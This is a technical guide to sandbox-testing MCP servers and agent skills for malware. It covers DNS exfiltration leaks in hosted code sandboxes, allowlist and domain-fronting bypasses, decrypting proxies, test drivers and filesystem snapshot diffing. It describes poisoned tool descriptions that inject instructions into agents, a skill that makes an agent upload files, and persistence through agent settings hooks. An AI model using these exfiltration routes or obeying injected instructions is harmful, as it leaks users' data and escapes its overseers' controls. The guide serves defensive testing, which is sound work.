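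Leovilhena later found a similar gap with Podman, where an internal network still resolved outside names until the `--dns=none` option turned the resolver off.

#### Two hosted sandboxes

ChatGPT runs its data-analysis code in a container that OpenAI described as unable to make direct outbound requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that direct connections failed but name lookups still worked. In the team's demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a customised ChatGPT acting as a doctor, and the patient's name and the model's medical assessment reached the researchers' server. The user saw no request for approval, and when asked, ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere. OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence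 that anyone exploited it maliciously.

The other case took longer to fix. Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code for AI agents, and AWS advertised its Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026) told AWS on 1 September 2025 that DNS lookups could still leave the sandbox. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but withdrew it by mid-November. In December it decided to change the documentation instead, and later explained that DNS was on so that code could use Amazon's S3 storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the leak on 15 April. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) classified the case as a hazard, with no harm reported.

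The Code Interpreter runs in Firecracker microVMs, but these made no difference because the code could use the service's DNS resolver without breaking out of the virtual machine. AWS had also recommended a different setting, VPC mode, to customers who wanted complete control of their traffic. Gębala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested that mode on 26 April 2026 and found that DNS lookups still got out unless the customer added a DNS firewall.

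In *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) also used DNS to get results from their test programs out of seven such sandboxes.

#### Closing the leak and checking that it is closed

A container started with `--network none` has no path to an outside DNS resolver. If a test needs a resolver, that resolver should run inside the sandbox, answer every query itself and forward none. It should also log the full name in each query, because the name may contain some of the data the package is trying to send. Other refused attempts never show that data.

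If some lookups have to reach the internet, the resolver needs an allowlist. Docker's *Default security posture* describes this arrangement for the company's current agent sandboxes, where an internal resolver enforces the network policy. The sandboxes also block TCP connections unless a rule explicitly allows them, turn UDP off by default and block direct ICMP (the protocol behind `ping`). Connection rules are needed as well as name filtering because a program that connects straight to a numeric address never makes a lookup, as AWS points out.

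An error message inside the sandbox does not prove that a leak is closed. When BeyondTrust first tested AgentCore, its command appeared to fail, but the lookup had already reached an outside server. A tester should look up a unique name under a domain they control, then check the name server's log for it. Leovilhena's project tests real containers by attempting a connection, a lookup and access to the host's network, all of which must fail. Such checks can catch unexpected faults. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug that could let code reach the network when the policy listed no allowed domains, the setting a cautious tester would choose. Version 0.0.16 fixed it.

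### What gets through an allowlist

An allowlisting proxy refuses requests to any host that is not on its list. It can stop a package from contacting an unknown collection server while still letting the package use the service it was written for.

In Docker's network rules, `example.com` does not cover `api.example.com`, and `*.example.com` does not cover `example.com` itself. Docker's guide also reverses the usual meaning of the mode names. Its "allowlist mode" permits everything except blocked destinations, so a tester who wants to block everything except permitted destinations needs "denylist mode".

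An allowed domain can also lead to a private address, because its owner decides where it points. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a proxy in OpenAI's coding agent that checks the address a host resolves to, even if the host is allowed, and refuses private addresses by default. An allowed page can redirect a program to an internal address, so Leovilhena's fetching tool repeats its checks after every redirect.

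None of these checks controls what the package sends to a permitted host. A package that may use `github.com` can reach anything on GitHub, including an attacker's repository. Anthropic and Docker both warn that allowing such broad domains can lead to exfiltration. Narrower lists help, but they cannot stop a package from misusing a service it needs. For example, postmark-mcp sent its unwanted copies of emails through the mail provider it was built to use. Even a small field can carry data. Leovilhena's tool does not let the model set the User-Agent header, which identifies the software making a web request, because a model under an attacker's influence could put stolen text in it.

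A tester can at least keep real credentials away from the package. In Docker's current sandboxes, a proxy on the host adds credentials to outgoing requests, so code inside the sandbox cannot read their values. The package can still use the account for anything the credentials permit while the test runs, so a throwaway account with no real data is safer.

Allowlists that check only the requested hostname can also be bypassed by domain fronting. An HTTPS client sends a hostname in readable form while setting up the connection, then sends a hostname again inside the encrypted request. The two normally match, but some large hosting networks route requests by the encrypted name, so traffic that appears to go to a permitted site can reach a different one.

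### Reading encrypted traffic at the proxy

The proxy has to decrypt an HTTPS connection to read it. The tester creates a certificate authority, a key that signs certificates for websites, and sets the container to trust it. When the package connects to a site, the proxy presents its own certificate for that site, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server.

The tester can then record the full web address, the headers and the data, and search them for canaries. The proxy can also compare the outer and inner hostnames and refuse a mismatch. But somebody has to configure the proxy to do these things. Docker's proxy, for example, decrypts HTTPS by default to enforce rules and add credentials, but Docker notes that its filtering does not inspect the content, and the sample log contains none of it.

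Decrypting traffic also breaks some legitimate software. Programs that use certificate pinning accept only a particular certificate or issuer, so they reject the proxy's. Others keep their own list of trusted authorities and ignore the container's system list. In *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a thread on Docker's user forum, a tool that searches AWS documentation failed because it found a self-signed certificate in the chain, although the agent's ordinary web search worked. A tester who saw only the failed call could mistake the certificate problem for a faulty or evasive package, so testers need to check every failure under a decrypting proxy for certificate errors.

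Docker handles pinned certificates with a bypass list. The proxy forwards connections to the listed hosts without decrypting them. It still checks the host and port but cannot inspect the content or detect domain fronting, so the tester learns no more about the data exchanged with those hosts than with an ordinary allowlist.

The proxy removes only the encryption that protects the connection. If a package encrypts or scrambles stolen data before sending it, the proxy will save unreadable text, and a simple search for a canary will miss it. The tester may still notice that the package sent several kilobytes of unreadable data after a request for an exchange rate, and can check the system call trace to see which files the process opened just before sending it.

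## Installing, starting and calling the tool

A sandbox can record only what a package does while it is running, so the tester has to make the package run much as it would on a user's computer. That takes more than calling its tools, because some malware acts before the first call and many benign servers don't start without extra setup.

### Six moments when the code can run

A package's author gets several chances to run code, and the tester should observe each one separately.

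| Moment | What sets the code off | How to observe it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Install script | The package manager installs the package | Take snapshots before and after installing, with no server running |
| Import | A program loads the package as a library | Load it in an otherwise empty Python or Node.js process and call nothing |
| Server start | The host runs the launch command | Take a snapshot before launch, then wait |
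| Tool listing | The client sends `tools/list` | Save the whole reply, and ask again at the end |
| Tool call | The agent sends `tools/call` | Take snapshots before and after each call |
| Shutdown | The host closes the server's standard input | Let the server exit by itself if it will, then take the last snapshot |

An install script affects everyone who installs the package, even people who never use it. One example is the npm package `mcp-server-github`, whose name imitates that of an official server. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), its install script sent out the computer's name and current folder on every installation. The import step matters mainly for libraries, such as MemTensor's Python package.

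Listing a server's tools is risky because the server's reply goes to the model. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, and the model may follow them even if nobody has called the tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls attacks that a server carries out before any tool call "line jumping". A poisoned description can work without changing any file, so the evidence is in the text of the reply. A server can also return harmless descriptions at first and different ones later, so the tester should request the list twice.

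Other malicious servers wait. Securelist describes an attack in which the first tool call makes the server collect credential files and environment variables.

By observing installation, startup and tool calls separately, a tester can see which one caused a change and whether the user could have prevented it by refusing a tool call. If the tester compared the filesystem only before and after the whole run, one suspicious file could go unnoticed among the thousands that an ordinary npm installation creates.

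The separation between start-up and tool calls is imperfect because a background task that begins at start-up may act during a later call. The tester can check for this by running the server again for the same length of time without calling any tools. If a file that appeared during the call appears again, the call probably didn't cause it.

### Malware that did not wait for a tool call

On 26 November 2026, the security firm Apiiro reported two MCP servers on GitHub disguised as helpers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. They were advertised as tools for checking a wallet's trading volume and its points towards token giveaways. A user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to the configuration of an agent such as Claude or Cursor. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the server's main function had a decorator, which is Python code that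 wraps extra code around a function. The decorator started a background thread as soon as the agent launched the server.

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports the timing from Apiiro's test on Windows. The server installed its dependencies, downloaded an encrypted payload about 18 seconds in, and loaded it into memory. The malware then wrote a file, disguised as part of the Edge browser, that replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' addresses. A later start reached the same point in about 7 seconds. The malware launched before the agent's first tool call, so refusing every call would not have prevented the infection.

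A first snapshot taken after start-up would have been too late, because the malicious thread was already running. If the disguised file had arrived by then, the snapshot would have recorded it as part of the normal state, and later comparisons would not have listed it. Stopping too early is also a problem, and Tan and colleagues' scans took a median of 3.2 seconds, shorter than either delay. The tester should therefore take the first snapshot before launch, and leave the server idle for a minute or so before the first call and again after the last. A minute would have been long enough in this case, but it would not catch malware that waits for days.

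The test conditions affect the evidence too. Without a network, the payload would never have arrived, and the main sign would have been an attempted connection in the system call trace. The later steps used Windows features, so a Linux sandbox would probably have shown only the early ones. The attackers also published nothing on npm or PyPI, so a service testing only registry releases would never have received these servers.

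The tester should also take a snapshot after a server fails to start. bdtechtalks points out in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the operating system runs the launch command whether or not a valid MCP connection follows. The command may already have taken effect even though the user sees a connection error.

### Fetching first, then installing offline

The package manager needs the network to download the package and its dependencies, but the install script usually runs in the same step and can use the same connection. Downloading everything first and then installing it without a network solves this problem.

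The tester first downloads the files without running any of the package's code. With npm, `--ignore-scripts` turns off install scripts, and the downloads stay in npm's cache. With Python, `pip download --only-binary=:all:` accepts only ready-built packages. Without that option, pip may download source code and run its build script to find out what it depends on. The tester should still do this in a disposable container with no secrets in it, real or fake, and record the version and hash of every download so that the result applies to a known piece of code.

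In the second step, the tester copies the downloads into the sandbox, disconnects the network, takes a snapshot and installs with scripts turned on. The command is `npm install --offline`, or `pip install --no-index --find-links` followed by the folder of downloads. The install script now runs but can't reach the network. The tester should launch the installed program directly, because `npx` may try to contact the registry again.

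Some legitimate install scripts fail offline because they download a web browser or a compiled component. The tester can download the file in advance or allow only its host through a proxy. Other packages install dependencies later than expected. The fake exchange servers did so at start-up, so an offline test might have stopped there with an error about a missing library.

### An automatic driver

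Testing more than a few servers by hand is impractical, so testers use a driver, a program that takes the place of the host application. The driver starts the server, sends it messages and saves the replies. SandScope, the scanner that Tan and colleagues built, includes a driver for servers that use standard input and output.

#### Connecting

The driver first has to connect using a method the server supports. Older servers require an opening handshake. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the two sides use it to agree on a protocol version and exchange lists of the features they support. With newer servers, the driver can skip the handshake and, optionally, send a `server/discover` request to learn what the server supports. Both kinds of server are in use, so the driver needs both methods. It should restart the server between attempts so that an error in one can't affect the other.

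#### Building the arguments

The driver then sends `tools/list`. The reply includes a schema for each tool, which specifies the names and types of its arguments. Here is a small schema for an imaginary tool that searches notes:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": {"type": "string"},
    "query": {"type": "string"},
    "format": {"enum": ["text", "html"]},
    "limit": {"type": "integer"},
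    "options": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"ignore_case": {"type": "boolean"}},
      "required": ["ignore_case"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["path", "query", "format", "limit", "options"]
}
```

SandScope uses simple rules to fill in such a schema. An argument that looks like a file path gets the path of a planted file, and any other string gets a unique marker. Numbers get a small constant, true-or-false values get true, and a list of choices gets its first entry. For an object inside the schema, the driver applies the same rules to the required fields. The result might be:

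```json
{
  "path": "/home/tester/project/notes.txt",
  "query": "canary-arg-7f3a91",
  "format": "text",
  "limit": 1,
  "options": {"ignore_case": true}
}
```

These arguments are valid but not very useful. The notes presumably don't contain the marker, so the search will find nothing and much of the tool's code may never run. It is better to search for a word that is in the file. Some arguments must come from an earlier reply. The Model Context Protocol release notes for the July revision advise servers that keep information between calls to return a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back later. A made-up string will not match any handle, so the driver has to copy the real one.

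#### Making the calls

SandScope skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest side effects, such as deleting, writing, installing or executing. This is sensible when a tool is connected to a real account, but in a disposable sandbox it leaves out the tools that most need testing. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent skills, found that confirmed attacks were concentrated in tools that run commands, write files, install skills or start processes, while tools that only read had almost none. A driver that works entirely with fake data should therefore call every tool.

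Under the July revision, a server that needs a confirmation or a missing value partway through a call returns the result type `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. A driver without prepared answers would leave the tool's main code untested. Each call and the whole run need time limits, and the tester should record a call that exceeds its limit as untested rather than clean. SandScope's driver logs a failed call and moves on to the next tool.

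#### Resetting, and when not to

If the driver restores the sandbox after each call, any change it finds belongs to that call. But some harmful effects need two calls. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool blocks dangerous commands but doesn't check the contents of scripts, so an attacker can use the first tool to write a forbidden command into a script and the second to run it.

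The team confirmed 19 cases of this general kind in a sandbox. None showed the harmful effect when the team called only the last tool in each sequence, so a driver that always resets would have missed all 19.

Testing every sequence soon requires many runs. The servers in that study averaged about nine tools each, which gives 72 ordered pairs and 504 ordered sequences of three. Zha and colleagues narrow the search to tools that can use something another tool produces. A practical approach is to call each tool alone, resetting the sandbox between calls, then call those linked tools in order without resetting it.

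### How many servers start

The best figures on coverage come from MCP-FSD, a system that Huang and colleagues built to find tools that leak credential files. The team catalogued 21,097 servers and tried to start 7,222 of them (34.2%) in the measurement pass. The others included forks, archived projects, servers hosted elsewhere and projects whose code was unavailable, all of which the team left out. The 4,806 servers that started and listed their tools, 23% of the catalogue, went on to the next stage.

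SandScope completed shallow scans of 35 of 100 popular repositories, in which it started the server, listed the tools and attempted some calls. Nine of the 100 had nothing for it to run. Of the other 56, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start or connect, and six failed or ran out of time during a call. The choice of repositories partly explains the low total. SandScope succeeded with 28 of 42 dedicated MCP servers but only seven of 49 broader projects, many of which contained examples or libraries.

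| Language | Servers that started in MCP-FSD | Scans that SandScope completed |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 86.3% | 8 of 24 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 72.7% | 25 of 54 |
| C# and other .NET | 34.2% | None in the sample |
| Go | 23.5% | 2 of 11 |
| Rust | 11.9% | 0 of 2 |

The columns measure different things, since a server can start and still fail the rest of a scan. Both studies had much more success with Python and JavaScript servers than with Go or Rust ones. After the measurement pass, 97% of the servers left in MCP-FSD's collection were in Python or JavaScript, so its later results provide little evidence about servers in other languages.

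Some failures are easy to fix. For example, a server may not start without an access key, but a fake key is often enough to get as far as the tool list. If the tester can't fix the problem, they should report the package as untested.

### Why a skill needs a live agent

A skill has no server to start, and a tester who runs its scripts directly can miss an attack. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations that tells the agent always to run a "backup" script on the finished file. When an agent follows this instruction, the script uploads the presentation to an outside server. If a tester runs the script without naming a file, it prints a short usage message and exits.

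The tester therefore needs a real agent to drive the test. *MalSkillBench* describes a setup that runs OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, in a Docker container and gives it an ordinary request that matches the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring tools record file changes and system calls, including those of every process the agent starts. Each run is limited to 360 seconds.

#### Separating the model's traffic

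An agent has to connect to its language model, which usually runs on another company's computers. Such an agent can't work with `--network none`, so the sandbox has to allow at least one connection.

*MalSkillBench* excludes traffic to the agent's own model service when searching for suspicious connections. This is simple, but it would miss a malicious script that sends data to the same service under the attacker's account. Zhao and colleagues separate the skill's events from the routine activity of the agent and the sandbox. One way to do this is to sort events by the process that produced them. For example, a connection to the model service is expected from the agent's main process but not from a backup script.

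A stricter arrangement uses two containers. The agent runs in one, where a proxy adds the access key and allows connections only to the model. The skill's commands run in the other, which has no network. This works only if the agent can run commands in a different container. Running the model on the tester's own machine removes the need for an outside connection, though that model may respond to the skill differently from the one users have. A hosted model's provider receives much of what the agent reads, which is another reason to put only fake data in the sandbox.

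#### Agents that refuse or do something else

An agent may ignore a skill, refuse its instructions or make a mistake. *MalSkillBench* generated malicious skills and kept those whose attack it could verify in the sandbox. It verified 94.5% of the skills that relied on malicious code but only 75.8% of those that relied on written instructions, even though the second figure includes cases in which the agent noticed the attack and refused. The system could also rewrite and retry any skill that failed, so a single run of an unfamiliar skill would probably trigger the attack less often.

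The choice of model also affects what a test reveals. Hossain and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, and a newer one might have refused more of the harmful instructions. A refusal is good for the user, but it doesn't show the tester what the skill's scripts would have done.

Zhao and colleagues give each suspected behaviour one of three results. It is *confirmed* if the run shows the harm. It is *refuted* only if the suspicious step ran under complete monitoring and the harm did not follow. Everything else, including refusals and timeouts, is *inconclusive*. The same rule would suit MCP servers that fail to start.

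### Choosing what to send

The driver also needs inputs that expose the package's behaviour. The method that takes the fewest resources is fuzzing, which means automatically sending large numbers of unusual or hostile inputs. It needs no language model and works with servers written in any programming language.

mcp-sec-audit, the eBPF-based tool by Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, has a fuzzer that puts command injections and hostile file paths into tool arguments. Its dynamic runs flagged nine vulnerable servers to the static rules' two, but this says little about static analysis in general. The rules caught both Python servers and missed only the seven in JavaScript, which they could not read.

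The dynamic result is also weaker than it looks, because the five servers that shared a risk score of 60.7 had mostly different problems. Two were open to indirect prompt injection, one had malicious tools, one imitated another server's name, and one had outdated dependencies. The score may reflect something all five servers do, such as normal Node.js startup activity. Without harmless servers as controls, we can't tell whether an ordinary JavaScript server would get the same score.

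A language model can write inputs that fit the tool better. In MCP-FSD, the model proposes arguments, reads the server's response and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. It can also put a file path inside a valid Word document or image for tools that accept only those formats. Of the 150 vulnerable instances that Huang and colleagues confirmed, 144 needed only a plain path and six needed a formatted file. A fuzzer with a good list of paths might have found many of them at a lower cost. The model's help was more important when the attack had to get past an existing check, since the six formatted-file instances made up 16% of those 38 cases.

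Testers can try a skill with benign or hostile prompts, and Hossain and colleagues use both. Benign prompts ask for what the skill advertises, while hostile prompts try to make the agent misuse it. In one hostile session, the agent scheduled ten background jobs within 29 seconds, each set to repeat every minute. This is a real weakness, but the tester's prompt helped cause it. Harm that follows an ordinary request is much stronger evidence that the skill's author intended it.

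Testers can use static findings to direct the run to the most suspicious code. If the scanner reports that a skill may read an SSH key and send it away, Zhao and colleagues plant a fake key and ask the agent for help with a private code repository. The request sounds ordinary but should lead the agent to the suspicious step. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) applies a similar idea to MCP servers, looking for places where an attacker's input can reach a dangerous operation unchecked. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), VIPER-MCP covered 39,884 GitHub repositories and used a language model to generate the attacks.

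Running only the skills that a static scan flags saves a lot of work. Zhao and colleagues scanned 66,157 skills, ran only the 2,473 that looked suspicious, and confirmed 627 as malicious after manual review. But they did not run the other 63,684, so the dynamic tests could not catch any malicious skills the scanner had missed. On a benchmark of 117 malicious skills, the scanner had found 95.2% on average. Hossain and colleagues run a skill only if both their own analysis and an independent scanner flag it. A service with enough computing time should give every package at least a short run with ordinary inputs, and use static findings to decide which ones get a longer test.

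## Comparing files before and after a call

A tool call's response contains only what the server's code puts in it, so a tester who reads only the response can miss most of what the call did. Huang and colleagues documented an example in mcp-architect, an MCP server that keeps its data under one storage folder. The server adds a project ID supplied by the caller to the folder's path without checking that the resulting path stays inside the folder. The team sent an ID that pointed outside the folder, and the server wrote a harmless marker file there. The response contained no file contents, so searching it for planted secrets would have found nothing, but the new file on the disk showed that the write had happened. When the team repeated the call in a sandbox with restricted file access, the operating system blocked the write with a permission error.

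Nobody knows how common unauthorised writes are. Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 vulnerable instances, 136 of them by finding a planted secret in the response. The other 14 relied on different evidence, such as a side effect of a write. The team did not measure unauthorised writes systematically, which they say requires evidence from the filesystem as well as from responses. A tester can get the filesystem evidence by taking one snapshot before the call and another after it.

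### The algorithm

A snapshot, S, is a table with one row for each path in the sandbox. Each row has six fields, and each field can reveal a change that the others might not.

| Field | A change it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Type | A link replaces an ordinary file |
| Mode (permissions) | A text file becomes a program that the user can run |
| Owner | A file passes to another account |
| Size | A program adds a line to a log |
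| Content hash | New contents have the same length as the old |
| Link target | An existing link now leads to a different file |

Size and hash apply only to ordinary files, because the size of a folder says little about what is in it. The test then runs as follows:

1. Pause the sandbox and record S_before.
2. Resume it, call the tool, and wait for the response and any delayed activity.
3. Pause it again and record S_after.
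4. List every path whose row differs between the two tables. This list is the diff, D.
5. Remove the background noise, N, and the paths that the tool is meant to write, W.

```
D          = every path p where S_before(p) ≠ S_after(p)
suspicious = D − N − W
```

If a path exists in only one snapshot, its row in the other is empty, so D includes files that the package added or deleted. A renamed file appears twice, as a deletion and an addition with the same hash.

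Docker's `docker pause` command suspends every process in a container. Without the pause, the package could change files while the snapshot program is reading them, and the table would mix two different moments. The program can also miss new files. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, the Linux kernel's guide to the type of filesystem that Docker uses, explains that a program reading a merged folder gets a stored list of names, which doesn't include files added after the list was made.

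The snapshot program should record symbolic links without following them. If it reads the sandbox's files from the host, following a link planted by the package could lead it to the tester's own files. The program should also keep a copy of every changed file, because a hash can show that the contents changed but not what the new contents are.

The table leaves out modification times because programs often update them without changing anything else and can set them to any value. These times are still worth saving, since they can help the tester work out the order of events.

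### Noise and expected writes

Even a harmless server changes files when it runs. Docker's sample list of changes for a container running nginx, a common web server, has 19 entries. All are device files, temporary folders, logs, a file that stores the server's process ID, or the folders that contain these.

To find the background noise, the tester compares snapshots from the idle run described earlier, in which no tools are called. Several idle runs are better than one, because some files change only occasionally. The list of changes should usually be short enough to review. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a sandbox that quickly saves and restores its state, reports that each step taken by a coding agent changed about 0.005% of the filesystem on average.

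Subtracting the noise can also remove evidence. The fake exchange servers launched their malware at start-up, so any file it wrote would have appeared in the idle runs too. The tester should therefore subtract N only to find out what a particular call did, and review the idle runs separately. A good baseline for that review is the same sandbox running a trivial server that the tester wrote.

Broad exclusions cause a similar problem. If the tester ignores a whole cache folder because its contents change constantly, the comparison will miss any stolen data a package puts there. The tester should exclude exact paths where possible, and use a pattern only for files with random names. Searching every file in D for canaries before subtracting anything is safer still.

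The paths in W should come from the tool's description and configuration, not from the call's arguments. In the mcp-architect case, the argument selected the location outside the storage folder, so a rule that accepted any location named in the arguments would not have flagged the write.

Huang and colleagues' MCP-FSD works out the permitted paths automatically. A language model drafts a list from the launch settings, the tool's description and the arguments that look like paths. The system then adds any files the source code appears to need and checks that an ordinary call still succeeds. It will flag legitimate writes if the list is too narrow and miss harmful ones if it is too broad, but the team did not measure how accurate the lists are.

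Even a correct W specifies only where a tool may write, so the tester also needs to search expected output for canaries. A document converter's PDF, for example, could contain a private key.

### Five ways to find the changes

A tester can build D in several ways, which differ in what they cover and how long they take.

| Method | What it provides | Main gaps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing every file | Every lasting change in the folders it covers | Files that exist only briefly | Grows with the amount of data |
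| `docker diff` | Paths added, changed or deleted since Docker created the container | Contents, separate mounts and changes between calls | One command |
| Reading the upper layer | The changed files themselves and markers for deleted ones | Separate mounts and earlier versions of a file | Low, since it holds only changed files |
| Block or virtual-machine snapshot | A disk, a machine's memory or both at one moment | Needs a separate comparison to produce a list | From about 10 milliseconds to 2 seconds per snapshot |
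| Live file-event monitor | Each creation, write and deletion as it happens | File contents, and some events under heavy load | Runs throughout the test |

#### Hashing every file

Hashing is slow on a large disk, but it gives the most dependable result. In the hardened configuration described earlier, the image is read-only, so the tester has to hash only the test user's home folder and any other writable areas. One that is easy to forget is `/dev/shm`, a small in-memory folder that Docker leaves writable even with the `--read-only` option.

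Dong and colleagues put the time to save a sandbox by copying its directory file by file at 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Hashing reads the same data without writing a second copy, so hashing a small home folder should take a time near the low end of that range.

#### docker diff

The `docker diff` command marks each changed path with A for added, C for changed or D for deleted. It is useful for a quick look, but it covers everything since Docker created the container, not just the latest call. Comparing its output before and after the call only partly solves this, because a file that the package created at start-up and rewrote during the call is marked A both times.

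The command also compares files' metadata, not their contents. Docker Engine 29 and later use a storage system called containerd by default. With this system, Docker mounts the original image read-only and compares the container's files with it, as shown in *image_changes.go* in Debian's copy of the Docker source code. In the same copy, *changes_unix.go* checks each file's permissions, owner, group and device number, among other details. It ignores size and modification time for folders.

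According to a comment in Debian's *changes.go*, the comparison fails if code "intentionally hides a change by setting back mtime" (the modification time). A content hash would reveal the change because it does not depend on timestamps. *changes.go* also marks the parent folders of changed files as changed, which makes the list longer.

A more serious limitation is that `docker diff` misses changes to the test user's home folder in the hardened configuration. The command covers only the image and the writable layer on top of it, while the home folder is a separate in-memory filesystem created with `--tmpfs`. A package could copy private keys into that folder, and `docker diff` would not list them. To detect such changes, the tester has to hash the folder or store it in the writable layer.

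#### Reading the upper layer

In OverlayFS, the Linux filesystem behind Docker's image layers, the writable layer is called the upper layer. A tester with root access to the host can read it directly. It contains only what has changed since the container started, so hashing it before and after every call takes little time.

According to Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver*, changing even one byte of a file from the image copies the whole file into the container's writable layer. OverlayFS cannot delete a file from the read-only image, so it creates a whiteout, a marker that hides the file. For a deleted folder, it creates an opaque directory, which hides the folder's contents in the image. A tester who does not recognise these markers could mistake a deletion for a new file.

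A file in the upper layer may also be identical to the original. Brown explains that a program can trigger the copy by opening a file for writing without writing anything, or by creating a hard link (a second name for the same file). With the metacopy feature, changing a file's permissions copies only its metadata, so the file in the upper layer contains no data. The tester should therefore compare hashes through the combined view that the container uses.

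Docker can attach separate storage areas, called volumes, to a container. Files written to a volume bypass the upper layer, so the tester has to examine each volume separately. Deleting the container also deletes its upper layer, according to Docker's *Storage drivers*, so the tester needs to copy the evidence first.

#### Block and virtual-machine snapshots

Btrfs, a Linux filesystem, and LVM, which manages disk volumes, can both save the state of a disk without copying all of it. Dong and colleagues say this takes 10 to 100 milliseconds. A Firecracker snapshot takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds, but it saves the virtual machine's memory and not its disk, so the tester needs a separate disk snapshot.

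An operating system often holds recent writes in memory before putting them on the disk. The tester should flush them with the `sync` command before taking a disk snapshot, or the newest files may be missing.

After taking a snapshot of this kind, the tester still has to open the two copies and compare their files. Doing this in another disposable virtual machine is safer, because a package with root access could have damaged the disk's structure in a way that exploits a flaw in the host's kernel.

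#### Live monitors

The sandbox behind *MalSkillBench* runs `inotifywait`, a program that reports file events, alongside a system call tracer. `inotifywait` can detect a temporary file that the package creates and deletes between snapshots. It can also report that a program opened a file, but it does not identify the program or save the file's contents.

`inotifywait` uses a Linux feature called inotify, which watches each folder separately. If a package creates a folder and immediately writes to it, the write may happen before the monitor starts watching the new folder. The kernel can also drop events under heavy load. It reports when this happens, and the tester should then treat the log as incomplete. A related feature, fanotify, can watch a whole filesystem and report the ID of the process that triggered each event, but it needs more privileges and should run on the host.

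For most packages, it is sensible to hash the writable areas before and after each call and run a live monitor throughout. Comparing the hashes reveals lasting changes, and the monitor records most of the temporary ones.

### An invented example: the document converter

In this invented example, a tester is examining an MCP server that converts text documents into PDFs. The sandbox has no network access, and the test user's home folder contains a sample report and a planted 1,200-byte private key. The tester asks the tool to convert the report, and the tool returns a success message. The diff has three entries.

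| Path in the home folder | Change | Size | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `project/report.pdf` | Added | 48,210 bytes | The output that the tester asked for |
| `.cache/converter/fonts.json` | Changed | 9,344 bytes | Also changed in the idle runs |
| `.cache/converter/.pending` | Added | 1,600 bytes | None |

The PDF belongs to W and the font list to N, which leaves the hidden file `.pending`. It contains a block of letters and digits that looks like base64, a way of writing any data as plain text. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters:

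```
1,200 bytes ÷ 3 = 400 groups
400 groups × 4  = 1,600 characters
```

The size fits the planted key but doesn't prove a match, because any file of 1,198 to 1,200 bytes produces 1,600 base64 characters. Some base64 programs also add line breaks, and with 76 characters per line the same key would take up 1,622 bytes. The tester therefore decodes the file and finds that the result matches the planted key exactly.

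The match proves that the server collected the key and stored a copy for later use. It does not prove that the server sent the key or tried to, because the diff would be the same if the code that sends the file had not run yet. The tester can look for a connection attempt in the system call trace, but the file is already enough to reject the package, because a converter has no legitimate reason to put a private key in its cache.

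A failed upload sometimes leaves a file like this because the program saves data to disk before sending it and deletes the copy only after the server confirms receipt. Email programs and crash reporters often do this to cope with unreliable connections, and a credential stealer can do the same. If the sandbox blocks the upload, the confirmation never comes and the copy stays on the disk.

If the network had been working, the converter might have sent the key and deleted `.pending` before the second snapshot, and the diff would have contained only the PDF and the font list. Cutting off the network can therefore make this kind of theft easier to find, although it does not help with a program that keeps the key only in memory. Legitimate software also leaves queue files, so the tester has to read the file before drawing a conclusion.

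### Changes that a diff catches well

A diff is most useful when an attack depends on a change that lasts.

#### Persistence and agent settings

Persistence means arranging for malicious code to run again later. Traditional malware may add a scheduled job, a background service or a line in the command shell's startup file. Each of these has to remain on the disk to work, so it will still be there for the second snapshot.

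AI agents provide new places to hide such code. *MalSkillBench* describes a real skill, `project-init`, whose setup script added a hook to the Claude Code settings file `.claude/settings.json`. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a certain point. Once the user had run the skill, this hook downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. A tester who checked only the traditional locations would have missed the hook.

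Docker's *Isolation layers* lists project files that can run commands during ordinary development work. The sandbox's sample project should contain as many of these files as possible, and any unexpected change to one deserves a close look.

| Files | When their commands can run |
|---|---|
| `.git/hooks/` | When the user commits, pushes or performs some other Git actions |
| `.github/workflows/` | When the user pushes code to GitHub |
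| `Makefile`, `package.json`, `Cargo.toml` | During a build or installation |
| `.vscode/tasks.json`, `.idea/` | When the user opens the project in an editor |
| `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml`, `.gemini/settings.json` | Automatically, through an agent's hooks and start-up commands |

#### Why git diff is not enough

If the sample project is a Git repository, `git diff` does not show changes to Git hooks. Git keeps these scripts in `.git/hooks`, and it does not track anything in the `.git` folder. A package could add a script that runs at every commit, and the output of `git diff` would be empty. Docker warns users about this and advises them to check the hooks folder separately.

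A snapshot of the whole filesystem avoids the problem as long as it includes the `.git` folder. The mode field matters because Git on Linux runs a hook only if the file is executable, so changing the permissions of an existing script is enough to activate it. The snapshot should also cover `.git/config`, which can point Git to hooks in a different folder.
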